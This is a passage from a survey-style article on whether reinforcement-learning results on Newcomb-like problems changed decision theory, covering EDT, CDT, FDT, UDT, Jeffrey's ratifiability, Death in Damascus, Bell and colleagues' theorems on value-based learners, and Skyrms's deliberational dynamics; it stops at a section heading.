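# Whether machine learning experiments on Newcomb-like problems changed decision theory

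## Newcomb's problem, ratifiability and the theories in question

Decision theory is the study of how an agent with given beliefs and goals ought to choose. Rival theories agree about most choices but disagree about Newcomb-like problems, where the outcome depends on a prediction or a copy of the agent's choice as well as on the choice itself. Philosophers have argued over such problems since 1969. Around 2016, researchers began to run learning programs in them, and a 2021 theorem showed that a large class of these programs can settle only on "ratifiable" behaviour, a notion the philosopher Richard Jeffrey proposed in the early 1980s. This gave philosophers who work on ratifiability and deliberation reason to take notice, along with the AI-safety theorists who had meanwhile developed functional and updateless decision theory. Whether the experiments changed either group's theory depends on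 what that group held beforehand.

### One box or two

The physicist William Newcomb devised the problem, and Robert Nozick brought it into philosophy in 1969. An agent faces two boxes. Box A is transparent and holds $1,000. Box B is opaque and holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent may take B alone ("one-boxing") or take both ("two-boxing"). A predictor who has been right 99% of the time has already decided what to put in B and left. She put in the million if she expected one-boxing and nothing if she expected two-boxing.

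Evidential decision theory (EDT) is the rule of choosing the act that would be the best news to learn you had chosen. An EDT agent therefore weighs each outcome by its probability given the act:

- One box: 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000
- Two boxes: 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000

She takes one box. With these payoffs, one-boxing has the higher expected value whenever the predictor is more than 50.05% accurate.

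Causal decision theory (CDT) is the rule of choosing the act whose expected causal consequences are best. Nothing the agent does now can change what is in B, so a CDT agent uses the same probability p that B is full on both lines:

- One box: p × $1,000,000
- Two boxes: p × $1,000,000 + $1,000

Two-boxing is better by $1,000 whatever p is. *Metatickles and Ratificationism* (Sobel 1986) traced the idea of two competing kinds of expected utility to a letter that Robert Stalnaker sent to David Lewis in 1972. *Counterfactuals and Two Kinds of Expected Utility* (Gibbard and Harper 1978) developed the idea.

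One-boxers point out that they leave with a million dollars and two-boxers with a thousand. The usual causal reply comes from the philosopher James Joyce, in a dialogue reproduced in Arbital's *Introduction to Logical Decision Theory for Analytic Philosophers*. His two-boxer, Rachel, admits that she would be richer if she were the one-boxing type. But she says that wishing to be that type means wishing for the options such a person gets, and that she chose correctly given her own options. The dispute depends on whether an agent's type is a fixed background fact, like her height, or something she settles by deliberating.

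### Functional and updateless decision theory

Functional decision theory (FDT) came from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI-safety organisation outside academic philosophy. In *Functional Decision Theory*, Yudkowsky and Soares (2017) propose that an agent should choose as if fixing the output of the decision procedure that she, her copies and her predictors all compute. They compare the agent and the predictor to two calculators that don't influence each other but, if both work, must give the same answer to the same sum. When an FDT agent supposes that her procedure outputs "one box", she also supposes a 99% chance that B is full. She therefore expects $990,000 from taking one box and $11,000 from taking both, so she takes one. EDT gives the same figures, but the theories disagree in a case where smoking is harmless and a lesion causes both a love of smoking and cancer. An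 EDT agent abstains, because smoking would be evidence that she has the lesion. An FDT agent smokes, as a CDT agent does, because the lesion does not compute anyone's decision. To apply FDT, however, the agent needs a map of everything that depends on her procedure's output, and Yudkowsky and Soares concede that nobody yet knows how to derive one from observation.

Updateless decision theory (UDT) is older than FDT. Wei Dai, a computer engineer, set it out in 2009 on the internet forum LessWrong, and Yudkowsky and Soares list him among their forerunners. A UDT agent follows the policy that looked best before she observed anything, where a policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. This matters when box B is transparent too, and the predictor fills it only if she expects the agent to leave the $1,000 behind on seeing both boxes full. An agent who starts to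 deliberate only after seeing the million will take both boxes, whether she reasons by CDT or by EDT. Judged in advance, with a 99% predictor, the policy of leaving the $1,000 is worth about $990,000 and the policy of taking it about $11,000, so the UDT agent leaves the $1,000 even though she can see that both boxes are full. UDT and FDT overlap heavily. In Arbital's version of the FDT formula, the agent picks a whole policy, which makes FDT updateless as well. In the equation in Yudkowsky and Soares's paper, she picks a single action, though they say in a footnote that they prefer policies.

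### Ratifiability and Death in Damascus

Jeffrey proposed ratifiability to repair his own theory. His book *The Logic of Decision* (1965) had given EDT its best-known form, but Newcomb's problem persuaded him that the theory sometimes picked the wrong act. In the second edition (1983), he added a test because he wanted to fix this without writing causes into the theory. An act is ratifiable if it looks at least as good as every alternative, given the probabilities you would have once you had finally decided on it. Sobel quotes Jeffrey's slogan for the idea: "Choose for the person you expect to be when you have chosen."

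Skyrms (1990), in *Ratifiability and the Logic of Decision*, turned the test into a formula. Let U(X | Y) stand for the causal expected utility of act X, worked out with the probabilities the agent would have on learning that she does Y. Then act A is ratifiable if U(A | A) ≥ U(B | A) for every alternative B. With the 99% predictor, Newcomb's problem gives these values:

| The agent supposes she will take | Value of one-boxing | Value of two-boxing |
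|---|---|---|
| One box | $990,000 | $991,000 |
| Two boxes | $10,000 | $11,000 |

An agent who expects to take one box expects it to be full, and would do better by taking both, so one-boxing is not ratifiable. Two-boxing is the only act she would still prefer after deciding on it, which makes it the only ratifiable one. She nevertheless earns less by two-boxing, with an average of $11,000 instead of $990,000.

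Some problems have no stable choice at all. The standard case is *Death in Damascus*, which Gibbard and Harper had put into their 1978 paper, five years before Jeffrey's second edition. A man meets Death in Damascus. Death looks surprised and says that he is coming for him tomorrow. The terrified man buys a camel and rides to Aleppo, and the next day Death knocks at his door there. Death had been surprised, he explains, to see the man in Damascus, because he knew their appointment was in Aleppo. (The tale is much older than the paper; Somerset Maugham used a version in a play of 1934.)

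Gibbard and Harper turn the story into a decision problem by adding that Death works from an appointment book, drawn up weeks ahead from very reliable predictions, and that the man dies only if the book names the city where he will be. The man knows all this. Suppose the book is right 99 times in 100. If he settles on Aleppo, he should think that Death is almost certainly waiting there, which gives him a 1% chance of living if he goes and a 99% chance if he stays. So he should stay. But once he settles on staying, the same figures apply with the cities swapped, and he should go. Whichever he decides, he then has a reason to reverse his decision, so neither act is ratifiable.

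He can toss a coin. If the predictor can foresee that he will toss it but not how it will land, Death is equally likely to be in either city, so neither gives him a better chance. The even mixture only just passes Jeffrey's test, because on the supposition that he chooses it, going to Aleppo for certain looks exactly as good. Skyrms warns against taking such mixtures for granted, because randomising might carry a penalty or the predictor might also foresee the outcome of the toss. Arbital also objects that once the toss has come out for Damascus, the man has his old reason to leave for Aleppo and may have to decide all over again on the road.

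There are also problems in which a ratifiable act exists but is a bad choice. Schwarz's *Back to ratificationism?* gives an example based on a point Skyrms made in 1984. You may open a black box, open a white box, or open neither and collect one cent. If the predictor expected you to open the black box, she put $2 in it and $1,000,000 in the white one. If she expected you to open the white box, she put $1 in it and $1,000 in the black one. If she expected you to open neither, she left both empty. Whichever box you open, you will have reason to wish you had opened the other. Opening neither is the only ratifiable choice, because if you suppose that you will make it, you should expect both boxes to be empty. An agent who insisted on ratifiable acts would therefore get one cent, while an agent who was correctly predicted to open either box would get at least a dollar.

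Jeffrey lost confidence in his ratifiability test almost as soon as he had published it. According to Sobel, Bas van Fraassen suggested a prisoner's dilemma between two people so alike that if something stopped one of them from confessing after he had decided to, it would probably stop the other too. Jeffrey was sure that confessing was right in this case. But staying silent passed his test and confessing failed it, because he had defined the test in purely evidential terms, and a slip between decision and act was still evidence about the other prisoner. He inserted an "alas!" into the new edition to admit that ratifiability did not give the right answer in every case. Skyrms's formula avoids this problem, but it requires the causal judgments that Jeffrey had hoped to do without, since the theorist must first say which facts lie outside the agent's influence.

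Whenever the man in Damascus leans towards one city, he gains a reason to lean towards the other. Deliberational dynamics is the study of such deliberators, who keep revising the probabilities of their own acts until the probabilities stop changing. Suppose that he starts out 70% sure that he will ride to Aleppo. Then Death is probably in Aleppo, so Damascus looks safer and he becomes a little less sure of going. He recalculates from there, and if his steps are small enough he drifts towards 50%, where the two cities look equally dangerous and he stops revising. Skyrms gave the fullest account of this process in a 1990 book. When the dangers are unequal, the probabilities settle at a different point. In Skyrms's "Mean Demon" problem, a demon who foresees the agent's act punishes one act by 50 and the other by 100, and the two look equally bad only when the agent gives a probability of 2/3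 to the act with the milder punishment.

### Agents that learn from reward

All the agents so far have the advantage that somebody has described the problem to them. They know the payoffs, that there is a predictor and how good she is, and they can ask what would follow if they chose otherwise. Yudkowsky and Soares say that they compare their three imaginary agents (one each for EDT, CDT and FDT) only where the agents' models accurately portray the situation.

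A value-based learner has no such description. It is a program that estimates the reward of each action from experience and favours the action with the highest estimate. In the simplest version it keeps one number per action. After each round it moves the number for the action it took part of the way towards the reward it received:

new estimate = old estimate + step size × (reward − old estimate)

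If the program's estimate for one-boxing is $500,000, the step size is 0.1 and one-boxing pays $1,000,000 that round, the new estimate is $550,000. The estimate for two-boxing does not change, because the round gave no information about it. The program occasionally picks an action with a lower estimate so that it keeps updating the estimates for all actions. It has to play many rounds, whereas the agent in the philosophers' version of the problem plays only once.

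That update rule does not refer to a predictor, a cause or a decision procedure. A programmer who writes it has not chosen between EDT and CDT, and certainly has not chosen FDT, whose agent needs the map of dependencies as an input. Whether the program ends up one-boxing or two-boxing depends on how the rule interacts with the rewards. This makes the result worth finding out, but it also means the result may not bear on how an agent who understands her situation ought to choose.

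Since a learner acts repeatedly, and not always in the same way, ratifiability has to cover policies as well as single acts. A policy is ratifiable if every action it chooses is best, given an environment that predicts that policy. It is optimal if it has the highest expected reward, counting the environment's reaction to it. In Newcomb's problem, always two-boxing is ratifiable, but always one-boxing has a far higher expected reward. In Damascus, the fifty-fifty policy is ratifiable and neither pure policy is.

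### When a result changes a theory

Theorists can use an experimental result in several ways, and a citation count does not distinguish between them. It helps to separate four levels of uptake. The examples are invented.

- Mention: "Researchers have also studied learning programs in Newcomb-like problems."
- Use as a tool: "We borrow their environment to test our new algorithm."
- Dispute: "Their learners abandon one-boxing, but this does not count against FDT, because the learners cannot represent the predictor."
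- Revision: "In view of their results I no longer hold that a rational deliberator always reaches an equilibrium."

Only dispute and revision count as changing a theory. A philosopher can mention a result, or an engineer can borrow an environment, without changing any thesis about rational choice. A revision changes the thesis itself. In a dispute the thesis may survive, but the theorist grants that the result might bear on it and has to give an argument that it did not need before, so the case for it changes.

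## What value-based learners do in Newcomb-like problems

Bell, Linsefors and colleagues (2021), in *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments*, asked what ordinary learning programs do when their surroundings react to a policy as well as to single actions. In their opening example, a company compares careful and aggressive driving styles by having a self-driving car pick one at random each day. Other drivers don't know which style the car has picked, so they behave the same way every day. The careful days presumably give better results, because the drop in crashes outweighs the slower trips. The company then puts a fleet of careful cars on the road. Drivers learn that these cars rarely take risks and begin to cut them off. Trips become much slower than they were in the trial, and part of the gain in safety disappears. The trial measured the value of driving carefully on a given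 day without the effects of a reputation for careful driving.

### A predictor who reads the policy

Researchers usually describe a learner's surroundings as a Markov decision process, in which the reward and the next state depend only on the current state and the action. Bell and colleagues define a Newcomblike decision process (NDP), in which both may also depend directly on the learner's policy. An NDP has five parts:

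- S, a finite set of states
- A, a finite set of actions
- T(s, a, π), which gives the next state, possibly at random, when the learner takes action a in state s while following policy π
- R(s, a, s′, π), which gives the reward for that step, again possibly at random and always within fixed bounds
- γ, a discount factor from 0 up to but not including 1, which sets how much less a reward counts for each step of delay

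The functions T and R are defined even for actions that the policy never takes. An NDP therefore specifies the reward for two-boxing when the predictor is certain of one-boxing. Skyrms needed a causal judgment to determine that reward, whereas here the modeller writes it into R. The environment also need not react sensibly to the policy, which is why Bell and colleagues do not simply use game theory, where the other players choose their best replies. Most of their examples have only one state, so the learner starts the same problem again in every round.

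In their version of Newcomb's problem, the full opaque box is worth 10 and the transparent box is worth 5. The predictor reads the learner's policy and fills the opaque box with probability p, where p is also the probability that the learner takes one box. The expected rewards are:

- One-boxing: 10p
- Two-boxing: 5 + 10p
- The policy as a whole: p × 10p + (1 − p) × (5 + 10p) = 5 + 5p

| Chance of one-boxing (p) | One-boxing earns | Two-boxing earns | The policy earns on average |
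|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 15 | 10 |
| 0.9 | 9 | 14 | 9.5 |
| 0.5 | 5 | 10 | 7.5 |
| 0.1 | 1 | 6 | 5.5 |
| 0 | 0 | 5 | 5 |

Suppose a learner starts at p = 0.9 and updates its estimates fast enough to match its changing policy. It estimates one-boxing at about 9 and two-boxing at about 14, so it starts taking both boxes more often. The predictor then fills the opaque box less often and both estimates drop, but the estimate for two-boxing stays 5 higher, so the learner keeps shifting toward two-boxing. It ends up always taking both boxes for an average of 5, although always taking one would have earned it 10. Its estimates are always accurate for its current policy, but it has no estimate of how much it would gain or lose by changing that policy.

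What a value-based learner does in Newcomb's problem depends on what the predictor can see. In most philosophers' versions, she foresees the act itself with some fixed accuracy, and the agent can't surprise her by randomising. Bell and colleagues note in a footnote that an ordinary Markov decision process can represent that version. With the 99% predictor, the learner's estimates approach the EDT figures of $990,000 for one box and $11,000 for two, and it learns to take one box. An earlier paper, *Reinforcement Learning in Conflicting Environments for Autonomous Vehicles* (2016), reports experiments in which unmodified learning algorithms faced Newcomb's problem and the prisoner's dilemma and settled on the choice that maximises expected utility. In Newcomb's problem, that means taking one box if the predictor is reliable.

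So the same program can end up one-boxing or two-boxing, depending on the predictor. If the predictor foresees acts, the learner's act in a given round is evidence about what is in the box. If she reads only the policy, the box is equally likely to be full whichever action the learner draws from that policy, so taking both boxes earns an extra 5. Bell and colleagues think the policy-reading predictor is more realistic for AI, because a program can at least act pseudo-randomly, while someone who has its source code may still be able to work out the probabilities.

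### Why a learner cannot settle on one-boxing

A value-based learner needs a rule that turns its estimates into a policy, and Bell and colleagues mainly discuss two. An ε-greedy learner takes the action with the highest estimate with probability 1 − ε and otherwise tries one of the others. A softmax learner gives each action a probability proportional to exp(estimate / β), where β is the "temperature". If the estimates are 6 and 5, the action with the higher estimate has a probability of 73% at a temperature of 1 and more than 99.99% at a temperature of 0.1. The programmer normally shrinks ε or β towards zero, so that the learner experiments a lot early on and very little later.

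Write q(a | π) for the true expected reward of action a while the environment expects policy π. In this notation, a ratifiable policy π takes only actions with the highest q(a | π). (Bell and colleagues call this "strongly ratifiable".) Their Theorem 2 is that if a learner's policy converges, it converges to a ratifiable one, at least in the states that the learner visits infinitely often. The theorem has two conditions:

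1. The learner is greedy in the limit. The probability that it takes an action whose estimate is below the best by any fixed margin goes to zero.
2. Its estimates are accurate in the limit. If the policy converges to some π, the estimates converge to the values q(a | π).

To prove this, suppose that the policy converges to π, and that some action is worse than the best one by an amount δ when the environment predicts π. By the second condition, the estimates approach the true values, so this action's estimate eventually stays at least δ/2 below the best. By the first condition, its probability then goes to zero, so π never takes it. In Newcomb's problem, a learner that settled on one-boxing would have estimates approaching 10 for one box and 15 for two. A greedy learner with those estimates takes two boxes, so it cannot have settled on one-boxing.

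The second condition is harder to establish. Bell and colleagues prove it for three standard update rules (Q-learning, SARSA and Expected SARSA). The proof assumes that rewards and transitions vary continuously with the policy, that the learner tries every action in every state infinitely often, and that its step sizes shrink at a suitable rate. A step size of 1/n for the nth update of an action meets the last requirement, but the constant step size of 0.1 in the earlier example does not, because each random reward would keep shifting the estimate. The theorem also covers learners that use a neural network in place of a table, as long as the network's estimates converge to the right values.

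The best-known result in this literature is therefore mathematical and did not rely on experiments. A simulation of Newcomb's problem could only have illustrated it. The paper's simulations concern two other problems and mostly address whether a learner converges at all, which Theorem 2 leaves open.

Ratifiability appears here although nobody programmed it in. Calculating q(a | π) means holding the environment's expectation fixed and varying only the action, as a CDT agent does when she treats the contents of the box as settled. A learner that converges therefore settles on a policy that a CDT agent, knowing it was her own, would see no reason to change. Bell and colleagues make this connection themselves. Some ratificationists distinguish a decision from the act it selects, often using causal notions. In an NDP, the policy can correspond to the decision, and the action drawn from it to the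 act.

A learner can benefit in Newcomb's problem if it stops experimenting. If it never tries two-boxing again, its estimate for two-boxing can stay wrong forever. Suppose the estimate is stuck at 6. The learner can then keep one-boxing and earning 10 a round, because it never learns that two-boxing would earn 15. For such learners, Theorem 5 requires only that the limit policy be "weakly ratifiable", meaning that all the actions the policy does take are equally good. Any policy that always takes the same action meets this condition, including one-boxing.

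Some optimal policies fail even the weak test. In one of the paper's examples, a policy takes the first of two actions with probability p. Both actions lose 100 × (p − 1/2)², and the first also earns a bonus of 1. The best policy takes the first action with probability 101/200 and averages a reward of about 0.5. But the first action's reward is always 1 higher than the second's, so a learner that keeps exploring can settle only on taking the first action every time, which gives a reward of −24.

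### Good and bad ratifiable policies

Theorem 3 states that every NDP whose rewards and transitions vary continuously with the policy has at least one ratifiable policy. To prove it, Bell and colleagues hold the rewards and transitions fixed at what they would be under some policy π. This gives an ordinary decision process, which always has at least one optimal policy. Kakutani's fixed-point theorem then guarantees that some π is optimal in its own decision process, which makes it ratifiable.

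Without continuity there may be no ratifiable policy. Suppose Death goes to Aleppo if the man's probability of riding there is at least one half, and otherwise stays in Damascus. Every policy then gives positive probability to the city where Death is waiting, so no policy is ratifiable, not even flipping a fair coin. Bell and colleagues expect continuity to hold in many realistic cases. For example, an observer who estimates the learner's probabilities from a sample of its behaviour will react gradually as those probabilities change.

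The existence of a ratifiable policy says little about how good it is. Four more problems from the paper show the range:

- In Death in Damascus, surviving pays 10 and dying pays 0. Death goes to each city with the probability that the learner gives it.
- Asymmetric Death in Damascus is the same except that meeting Death in Aleppo pays 5.
- In the Coordination Game, the learner plays against an opponent who draws moves from the learner's own policy. If both choose a they get 2 each, if both choose b they get 1 each, and otherwise they get nothing.
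- Loss-averse rock-paper-scissors has the same kind of opponent. A win pays 1, a draw pays 0 and a loss costs 10.

| Problem | Ratifiable policies (average reward) | Optimal policy (average reward) |
|---|---|---|
| Newcomb's problem | Always two boxes (5) | Always one box (10) |
| Death in Damascus | Aleppo with probability 1/2 (5) | The same |
| Asymmetric Death in Damascus | Aleppo with probability 2/3 (6.67) | The same |
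| Coordination Game | Always a (2); always b (1); a with probability 1/3 (0.67) | Always a (2) |
| Loss-averse rock-paper-scissors | Each move with probability 1/3 (−3) | Always the same move (0) |

In the Coordination Game, Theorem 2 does not determine which of the three policies a learner will reach, and one of them yields three times the reward of another. The result is worse in loss-averse rock-paper-scissors, where a fully exploring learner could settle only on mixing the three moves evenly, the worst policy available. Because the opponent mirrors the learner's policy, wins and losses are equally likely, and the average reward in rounds that aren't draws is −4.5. An even mix produces the fewest draws, so it has the lowest expected reward.

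The first two Damascus problems show that a value-based learner doesn't have to do badly when the environment predicts it. Bell and colleagues also consider ordinary rock-paper-scissors against an opponent who knows the learner's policy, where some value-based learners find the optimal policy of playing each move equally often at random. It is unusual in reinforcement learning for the optimal policy to require randomising. A Markov decision process always has a deterministic optimal policy, but in Death in Damascus every deterministic policy earns 0.

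### Learners that never converge

An ε-greedy learner that keeps exploring cannot converge in Death in Damascus. It could only converge to the fifty-fifty policy, which it never plays because it always gives probability 1 − ε to the city that currently has the higher estimate. Instead, it switches back and forth between the cities. Over many rounds it may visit each about half the time, but its payoff stays low because Death reads the policy of the current round. With ε = 0.01, the learner averages about 0.2 a round, compared with 5 for the fifty-fifty policy.

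One might blame this on the crudeness of the ε-greedy rule. A softmax learner can play any mixture, yet Bell and colleagues constructed a problem in which it cannot converge either. Their "Repellor Problem" has three actions. The expected reward of action i is

π(i + 1) + 4 × 13³ × π(i) × (π(1) − 1/4) × (π(2) − 1/4) × (π(3) − 1/4)

where π(i) is the probability of action i, and action 1 follows action 3. The second term applies only if all three probabilities are at least 1/4. The even mixture is the only ratifiable policy, so by Theorem 2 it is the only possible limit. But near the even mixture, the second term favours whichever action is already the most likely. If the probabilities are 34.3%, 33.3% and 32.3%, the expected rewards are about 2.05, 1.99 and 1.96. The learner therefore makes the first action more likely still and moves away from the only policy on which it could have settled.

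By Theorem 6, with probability 1 the learner's policy does not converge if the learner explores infinitely often, uses the same learning rate for all actions, and becomes ever more sensitive to small differences between its estimates. A softmax learner meets the last condition if its temperature falls to zero. At a low temperature it can hold an even mixture only if its estimates are almost exactly equal, and in the Repellor Problem the rewards keep pulling the estimates apart.

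Even if the policy never settles, the proportion of rounds in which the learner takes each action might. Theorems 7 to 9 limit what those proportions can be. They apply to one-state problems and to learners that almost certainly take the currently favoured action in any round, such as ε-greedy ones. An action is "frequent" if its long-run share of the rounds is above zero.

- Theorem 7: all frequent actions pay the same when the environment expects them. Call this common payoff U.
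- Theorem 8: if there are several frequent actions, then for each of them some other action pays at least as much while the environment expects the frequent one. Otherwise the learner would sooner or later get stuck on one of them.
- Theorem 9: suppose that the learner tries a further action infinitely often, but in a vanishing share of rounds, and that it does nearly all of this exploring while it favours one of the frequent actions. Then either the further action pays no more than U when the environment expects some frequent action, or it pays less than U when the environment expects the further action itself.

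Asymmetric Death in Damascus shows how the conditions work together. Going to Aleppo yields 5 when Death expects it, while staying in Damascus yields 0 when Death expects that, so by Theorem 7 the two actions cannot both be frequent. Theorem 9 rules out Damascus as the only frequent action, because U would then be 0, while Aleppo yields 10 when Death expects Damascus and 5 when he expects Aleppo. So if the proportions settle at all, an ε-greedy learner that explores in this way goes to Aleppo in almost every round and averages 5, although it could have averaged 6.67.

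By the same reasoning, two-boxing can be the only frequent action in Newcomb's problem, since one-boxing then pays nothing. More surprisingly, one-boxing can be too. U is then 10, and two-boxing pays 15 when the predictor expects one box but only 5 when she expects two. An ε-greedy learner that currently favours one box occasionally tries both and collects 15, which raises its estimate for two-boxing until it passes 10. The learner then switches to two-boxing. The predictor sees the new policy and leaves the opaque box empty, so the learner gets 5 and the estimate falls back below 10. The learner returns to one box until its experiments raise the estimate again. It never converges, so it does not contradict Theorem 2, yet it could take one box in nearly every round. The theorem rules out a fully exploring learner whose policy converges to one-boxing, so "value-based learners two-box" is too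 strong a summary of the paper.

### What the simulations add

Bell and colleagues used Asymmetric Death in Damascus to test how slowly a softmax learner must cool to converge. At a high temperature, a softmax learner chooses evenly between the two cities, regardless of what it has learned. In the symmetric problem this would look like success, so they chose the asymmetric version, where success means going to Aleppo with probability 2/3.

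They set the temperature at step n to n^(−k), so a larger k means faster cooling. Each run lasted 5,000 steps, and they counted it as convergent if the final estimate of Aleppo's value was at least 5.5. This cutoff lies between the 6.67 that Aleppo is worth under the ratifiable policy and the 5 earned by always riding to Aleppo. They made 20,000 runs for each value of k that was a multiple of 0.025, and 510,000 for each multiple of 0.005 between 0.5 and 0.55.

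The learner converged reliably when the cooling was slow enough. Bell and colleagues did the extra runs for exponents just above 0.5 because the curve of success rates has a kink at 0.5. They report that the kink shows up consistently and do not think it is an artefact, but they don't explain it. The kink may arise because the random error in an average of n rewards shrinks in proportion to n^(−0.5). For the learner to hold a mixture of 2/3 and 1/3, its two estimates must differ by about 0.69 times the temperature. If the temperature falls faster than the random error, chance differences between the estimates become large enough relative to the temperature to tip the learner towards one city. Nobody has proved that this causes the kink.

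The second set of simulations used loss-averse rock-paper-scissors. Five softmax runs, with a temperature of 1/log t at step t, fit the conjecture that a slowly cooling learner never converges in this game. In five ε-greedy runs with ε = 0.01, the learners swung from one move to another, and each swing lasted longer than the one before. While the learner mostly plays rock, so does its opponent, and paper earns the most. Once the learner has moved to paper, scissors earns the most. Each estimate is an average over the whole history, so it takes more and more rounds to overturn. Bell and colleagues believe that even the proportions of the three moves never settle here, but they could not prove this for either kind of learner. Their evidence is the ten runs and a plot of the expected direction of movement.

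An ε-greedy learner does better in this game by failing to converge. With ε = 0.01, it plays the same move as its mirror-image opponent in almost every round, so it mostly draws and loses about 0.09 a round on average. If it had converged to the ratifiable policy, it would have lost 3 a round.

The simulations add to the theorem by suggesting that convergence to a ratifiable mixture does happen in practice, that it depends on a technical setting (the cooling rate), and that it may fail in a fairly simple game. Bell and colleagues also found that convergence was slow for such easy problems. Whether one-boxing is ratifiable depends only on the payoffs, so these results don't affect it.

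### Learners that value policies

The learner two-boxes because it estimates the values of actions, even though it is choosing a policy and the predictor predicts that policy. Suppose instead that it keeps one estimate for "always take one box" and one for "always take both", and follows each policy long enough for the predictor to react. The estimates approach 10 and 5, so the learner takes one box. If it also tried policies that take one box with probability p, their average payoffs would be 5 + 5p, so it would still settle on p = 1.

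Bell and colleagues note that most other work on learning in Newcomb-like problems had proceeded this way. In *An Indirect-Evolution Approach to Newcomb's Problem* (Albert and Heiner 2001), the learning takes the form of evolution. Members of one population try to predict the choices of members of another by observing their types. One type takes its own predictability into account when it calculates expected utility, and therefore takes one box, while the other ignores its predictability and takes both. Evolution favours the one-boxing type because selection depends on how each type fares as a whole, and a type's earnings include the effect of being recognisable as that type. Albert and Heiner add a causal analysis to show that the result needs no unusual assumptions about causation, such as a choice that affects the past.

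Oesterheld (2018), in *Doing what has worked well in the past*, considers a single agent who meets a series of Newcomb-like problems and does whatever was followed by high rewards in similar problems before. Psychologists call this the law of effect. An agent who has received a million after taking one box and a thousand after taking both will take one box next time. Oesterheld shows that this procedure amounts to EDT. He calls the result trivial to prove but thinks it worth stating because people often find this description of EDT surprising. The result agrees with what value-based learners do when the predictor predicts acts, because there too the learner assigns values to the same thing that the predictor predicts.

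A program can also score policies without any learning. Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues' *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) describes an agent that calculates the guaranteed expected reward of each policy on a grid and picks the best. In their Newcomb's problem, the opaque box holds 10 or nothing and the transparent box holds 1. Always one-boxing earns 10 × accuracy on average and always two-boxing earns 10 × (1 − accuracy) + 1, so one-boxing is better when the predictor is more than 55% accurate. The agent took one box above that threshold and both below it. It also played optimally in Asymmetric Death in Damascus, where the best policy is randomized. But it had the payoffs and the predictor's accuracy from the start, and Aryal and colleagues state that in this setting there is nothing to learn. Their result shows that valuing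 policies gives the right answer when the agent already knows the problem, but not that an agent could discover the problem's structure from rewards.

Finding the best policy could take a long time. With ten states and two actions in each, there are only 20 action values to learn but 1,024 policies, not counting mixtures. The learner would have to follow each policy for many rounds, and the environment would have to respond to every change of policy. Bell and colleagues studied action values partly for this reason. Methods for learning action values are well developed, and most real situations are only partly Newcomb-like. For example, most of a self-driving car's surroundings react to what the car does, not to its policy. Bell and colleagues would rather extend the existing methods to detect and correct the failures than start again. They do mention one alternative, a network that learns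 to predict expected reward from a description of the policy, so the learner doesn't have to try every policy separately. In principle such a network avoids the two-boxing result, but when they wrote, researchers had tried the idea only in problems without a predictor.

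## The view that the experiments confirmed what theory already said

In Asymmetric Death in Damascus, Bell and colleagues' softmax learners settled on going to Aleppo with probability 2/3. Skyrms had published the same figure for the same problem 31 years earlier. Divide the payoffs of his Mean Demon problem by 10 and add 10, and they become the payoffs of the two cities:

| | Demon expected act 1 | Demon expected act 2 |
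|---|---|---|
| Act 1 (Aleppo) | −50 becomes 5 | 0 becomes 10 |
| Act 2 (Damascus) | 0 becomes 10 | −100 becomes 0 |

Rescaling the payoffs doesn't change what an agent prefers, any more than converting Celsius to Fahrenheit changes which day is warmer. Skyrms found the 2/3 by algebra, and no simulation could have overturned it. Someone who thinks the learning experiments only confirmed existing theory can also point out that philosophers already had an account of how an agent gets to 2/3, and that game theorists had been studying similar learning rules since 1951.

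### How a deliberator reaches two-thirds

Skyrms (1990) gave that account in *The Dynamics of Rational Deliberation*, and Pacuit (2012), in *Models of Strategic Reasoning*, sets it out step by step. The agent starts in a "state of indecision", which is a probability for each act that she might end up doing. She then repeats four steps:

1. She works out the expected utility of each act, given her current beliefs about the prediction.
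2. She averages these utilities, weighting each by the probability of its act. Skyrms calls this average the "status quo".
3. She raises the probability of acts that look better than the status quo and lowers the others.
4. She treats her new leanings as evidence about what the predictor expected, and updates her beliefs to match.

The agent keeps deliberating even after one option looks best at first. It would be incoherent for her to stop while she thinks that further evidence from her own leanings might change her decision.

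The third step needs a rule. Skyrms's main one works with the "gain" of each act, which is the amount by which its utility exceeds the status quo, or zero if it falls short:

new probability = (k × old probability + gain) / (k + sum of all gains)

The number k is an "index of caution". The larger it is, the smaller the agent's steps.

Suppose the man in Damascus thinks he will go to Aleppo with probability p, and that Death expects him there with the same probability. Aleppo is then worth 10 − 5p to him and Damascus 10p. At p = 0.5, Aleppo is worth 7.5, Damascus 5 and the status quo 6.25. Aleppo has a gain of 1.25 over the status quo and Damascus has none, so with k = 10 the new probability of Aleppo is 6.25/11.25, or 55.6%. He now thinks Death is slightly more likely to be in Aleppo, so the value of going there drops to 7.22 and the value of staying rises to 5.56. Aleppo still looks better,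 so he raises its probability again, by a smaller amount. He stops only when 10 − 5p = 10p, which gives p = 2/3 and makes both cities worth 6.67.

A different rule takes him to the same place. Joyce (2009), in *Ratifiability, Stability, and the Role of Act Probabilities in Decision Theory*, illustrates the model by multiplying the probability of each act by its utility and dividing by the status quo. Starting from 50%, the two rules give these probabilities of going to Aleppo:

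| Round | Skyrms's rule (k = 10) | Joyce's rule |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55.6% | 60.0% |
| 2 | 58.6% | 63.6% |
| 3 | 60.6% | 65.2% |
| 4 | 62.0% | 66.0% |
| 10 | 65.4% | 66.7% |

The agreement follows from a general result about rules that "seek the good". A rule does this if it raises the probability of an act only when the act beats the status quo, and if it raises the combined probability of all the acts that do. Pacuit states that all such rules have the same resting points, which are the states where no act beats the status quo. In such a state, every act the agent might do has the highest expected utility. That is also the condition for a ratifiable policy, so Skyrms's deliberator and a fully exploring value-based learner can come to rest only in the same states. In Newcomb's problem, two-boxing beats the status quo until the agent is certain of it, so she ends up taking both boxes.

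Two more of Bell and colleagues' results have counterparts in this model. They proved that a ratifiable policy exists whenever the environment reacts continuously to the policy. Pacuit gives a similar result for deliberators: if the rule seeks the good and the agent's beliefs about the world respond continuously to her leanings, her deliberation has an equilibrium. The second result is that learners that stop exploring can go on taking one box forever. Joyce's rule updates an act's probability by multiplying it, so a probability of zero stays at zero. An agent who starts out certain that she will one-box therefore stays certain, even though two-boxing looks better to her. Skyrms's rule would raise the probability of two-boxing from zero. Pacuit quotes a defence of leaving it at zero, which is that someone who is absolutely sure what she will do has no need to deliberate.

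### Earlier versions of the main theorem

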